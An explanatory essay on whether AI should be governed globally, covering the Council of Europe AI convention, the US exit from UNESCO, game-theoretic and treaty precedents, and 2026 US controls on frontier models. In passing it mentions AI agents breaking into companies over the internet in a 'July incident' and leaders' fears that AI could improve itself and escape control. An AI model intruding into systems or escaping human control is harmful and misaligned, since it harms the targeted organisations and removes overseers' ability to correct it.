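A binding treaty on AI does exist outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Holy See took part in the negotiations, and the United States signed under President Biden. Governments that ratify it must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can largely decide how to apply it to private companies, and it doesn't cover national defence. The negotiators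 had to leave out much of what worries supporters of a treaty to get a text that so many governments would accept.

### The United States leaves UNESCO

In July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again on 31 December 2026. It objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member and to what it called divisive social and cultural causes. It also accused UNESCO of promoting a "globalist, ideological agenda" for development, more than a year before Trump used the word "globalist" about AI.

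The United States previously left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. It was still formally a member when Leo, an American, spoke, and would remain one for another three months.

The American departure will cost UNESCO about 8% of its budget. It will have less effect on the legal force of the Recommendation, which could not compel American companies anyway. But the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, will no longer help write what UNESCO says about them. American officials can more easily dismiss a text they had no part in writing, and their objections will have less influence on its content.

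### The planned agreement with the Holy See

UNESCO and the Holy See had planned to sign a framework agreement on AI during the visit, but neither has published a signed text or any terms.

A framework agreement usually names the subjects on which two organisations will cooperate and leaves the details for later. This one might cover joint courses for teachers or research on how AI affects poor communities. The Church runs schools in countries where UNESCO has a small office and little money, so the agreement could reach classrooms that a declaration would not. It would bind only the two organisations, not OpenAI or the Chinese government.

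In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge that includes making AI systems transparent, inclusive and accountable. No outside body checks whether the companies keep the pledge.

### The case against global control

Trump's speech contained more slogans than arguments, but serious arguments support his position, starting with accountability. Americans who dislike how their government handles AI can vote it out, but nobody can vote out a UN official. Many UN members don't hold free elections, so a majority of governments may not represent a majority of people.

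Separate national rules can also protect people from a single mistake. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. The American drug regulator doubted its safety and never approved it for sale in those years, which spared most American families. If one world body had wrongly approved the drug, it would have been on sale everywhere. A world body that was too cautious could also keep a useful AI system from everyone.

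Rivals might also use an international body for their own ends. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition. That month China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. An American official could reasonably worry that such a body would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued their work in secret.

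The worry about cheating has a strong precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Governments that kept their word were less safe than they thought. AI could be even harder to police, because a company can copy a finished model onto a few disks.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. If rivals try to shape international standards, withdrawing from the talks makes it easier for them. The United States wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was adopted by consensus in March 2024. Training the most powerful models also takes huge data centres and specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors would find these more easily than a germ laboratory, at least until developers learn to train such models with far less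 computing power.

Trump's comparison with climate change doesn't help his case much. Xinhua reports that several American AI industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown because AI might improve itself and escape control. A slowdown would cost their companies money, and they are not environmental campaigners. Big companies sometimes welcome rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, so the leaders' proposals should be examined carefully, but this doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

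### The case for global control

AI systems can cause harm across borders. A program that finds weaknesses in software works as well against a hospital in Manila as against one in Ohio, wherever its developer is based. The companies in the July incident were both American, but the agents got in through the internet and could have reached a foreign company just as easily. Governments can use national law to punish developers in their own country, but they can do little about developers elsewhere.

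Competition makes this worse. Suppose two countries both think that a race to build powerful AI is dangerous, but each fears being left behind. The first country might rank the four possible results like this:

| | The other country slows down | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | Second best | Worst |
| **It races** | Best | Third best |

Racing gives the first country a better result whatever the second does. If the second country thinks the same way, both race and get their third choice, though both would prefer to slow down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can solve it if each side can check that the other is complying and respond if it isn't.

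The table also shows where Trump disagrees. He thinks the danger is small and the gains enormous, so he prefers a race to a joint slowdown and sees nothing to gain from an agreement. The dispute over institutions is therefore partly a dispute about how dangerous AI is. If Trump came to see the risk as greater, he might also become more willing to cooperate. Roytburg notes that Trump was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping in New York within days, and a deal between the two countries would cover most of the world's leading AI developers without giving the UN any control.

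Such a deal would not address Leo's main objection, that a few people would be deciding for everyone. In August he had warned of "economic colonialism". A UN advisory group looked in 2024 at seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries belonged to all of them and that 118, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none, though their governments have a seat at the UN. People in those 118 countries use AI systems that others designed, and many do low-paid work labelling training data.

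But a country can have a seat and still have little power. Paraguay and the United States cast equal votes on the scientific panel, but only the United States could get an AI company to change its plans. A strong international regulator would also concentrate power in a few hands, and a government that captured it could do more damage than any one company. Its supporters have to explain who would oversee it. Independent courts, published decisions and a narrow task would help, and Leo asked in October for people to be able to challenge decisions about AI.

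A treaty can succeed despite weak enforcement. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a reason to join. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering. But only a few companies made the chemicals, and they found substitutes. Advanced AI has no substitute and is expected to be far more profitable, so governments would find it much harder to give up.

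### American control at home

Trump's government does control AI models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary arrangement that gives officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concludes that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

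These actions are consistent with what Trump said about sovereignty, since he can hold that American officials, not foreigners, should control American companies. But the actions weaken his other reasons. A government that makes a company withdraw its best models evidently thinks some of the dangers are real and accepts sometimes slowing the industry down to deal with them.

They also affect people abroad. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on one of the two Anthropic models would have lost it for almost three weeks in June, and the Kenyan government had no vote on the decision and no right to appeal it. Rejecting global control leaves officials in Washington or Beijing to decide which of the most advanced systems are available to countries without leading AI companies.
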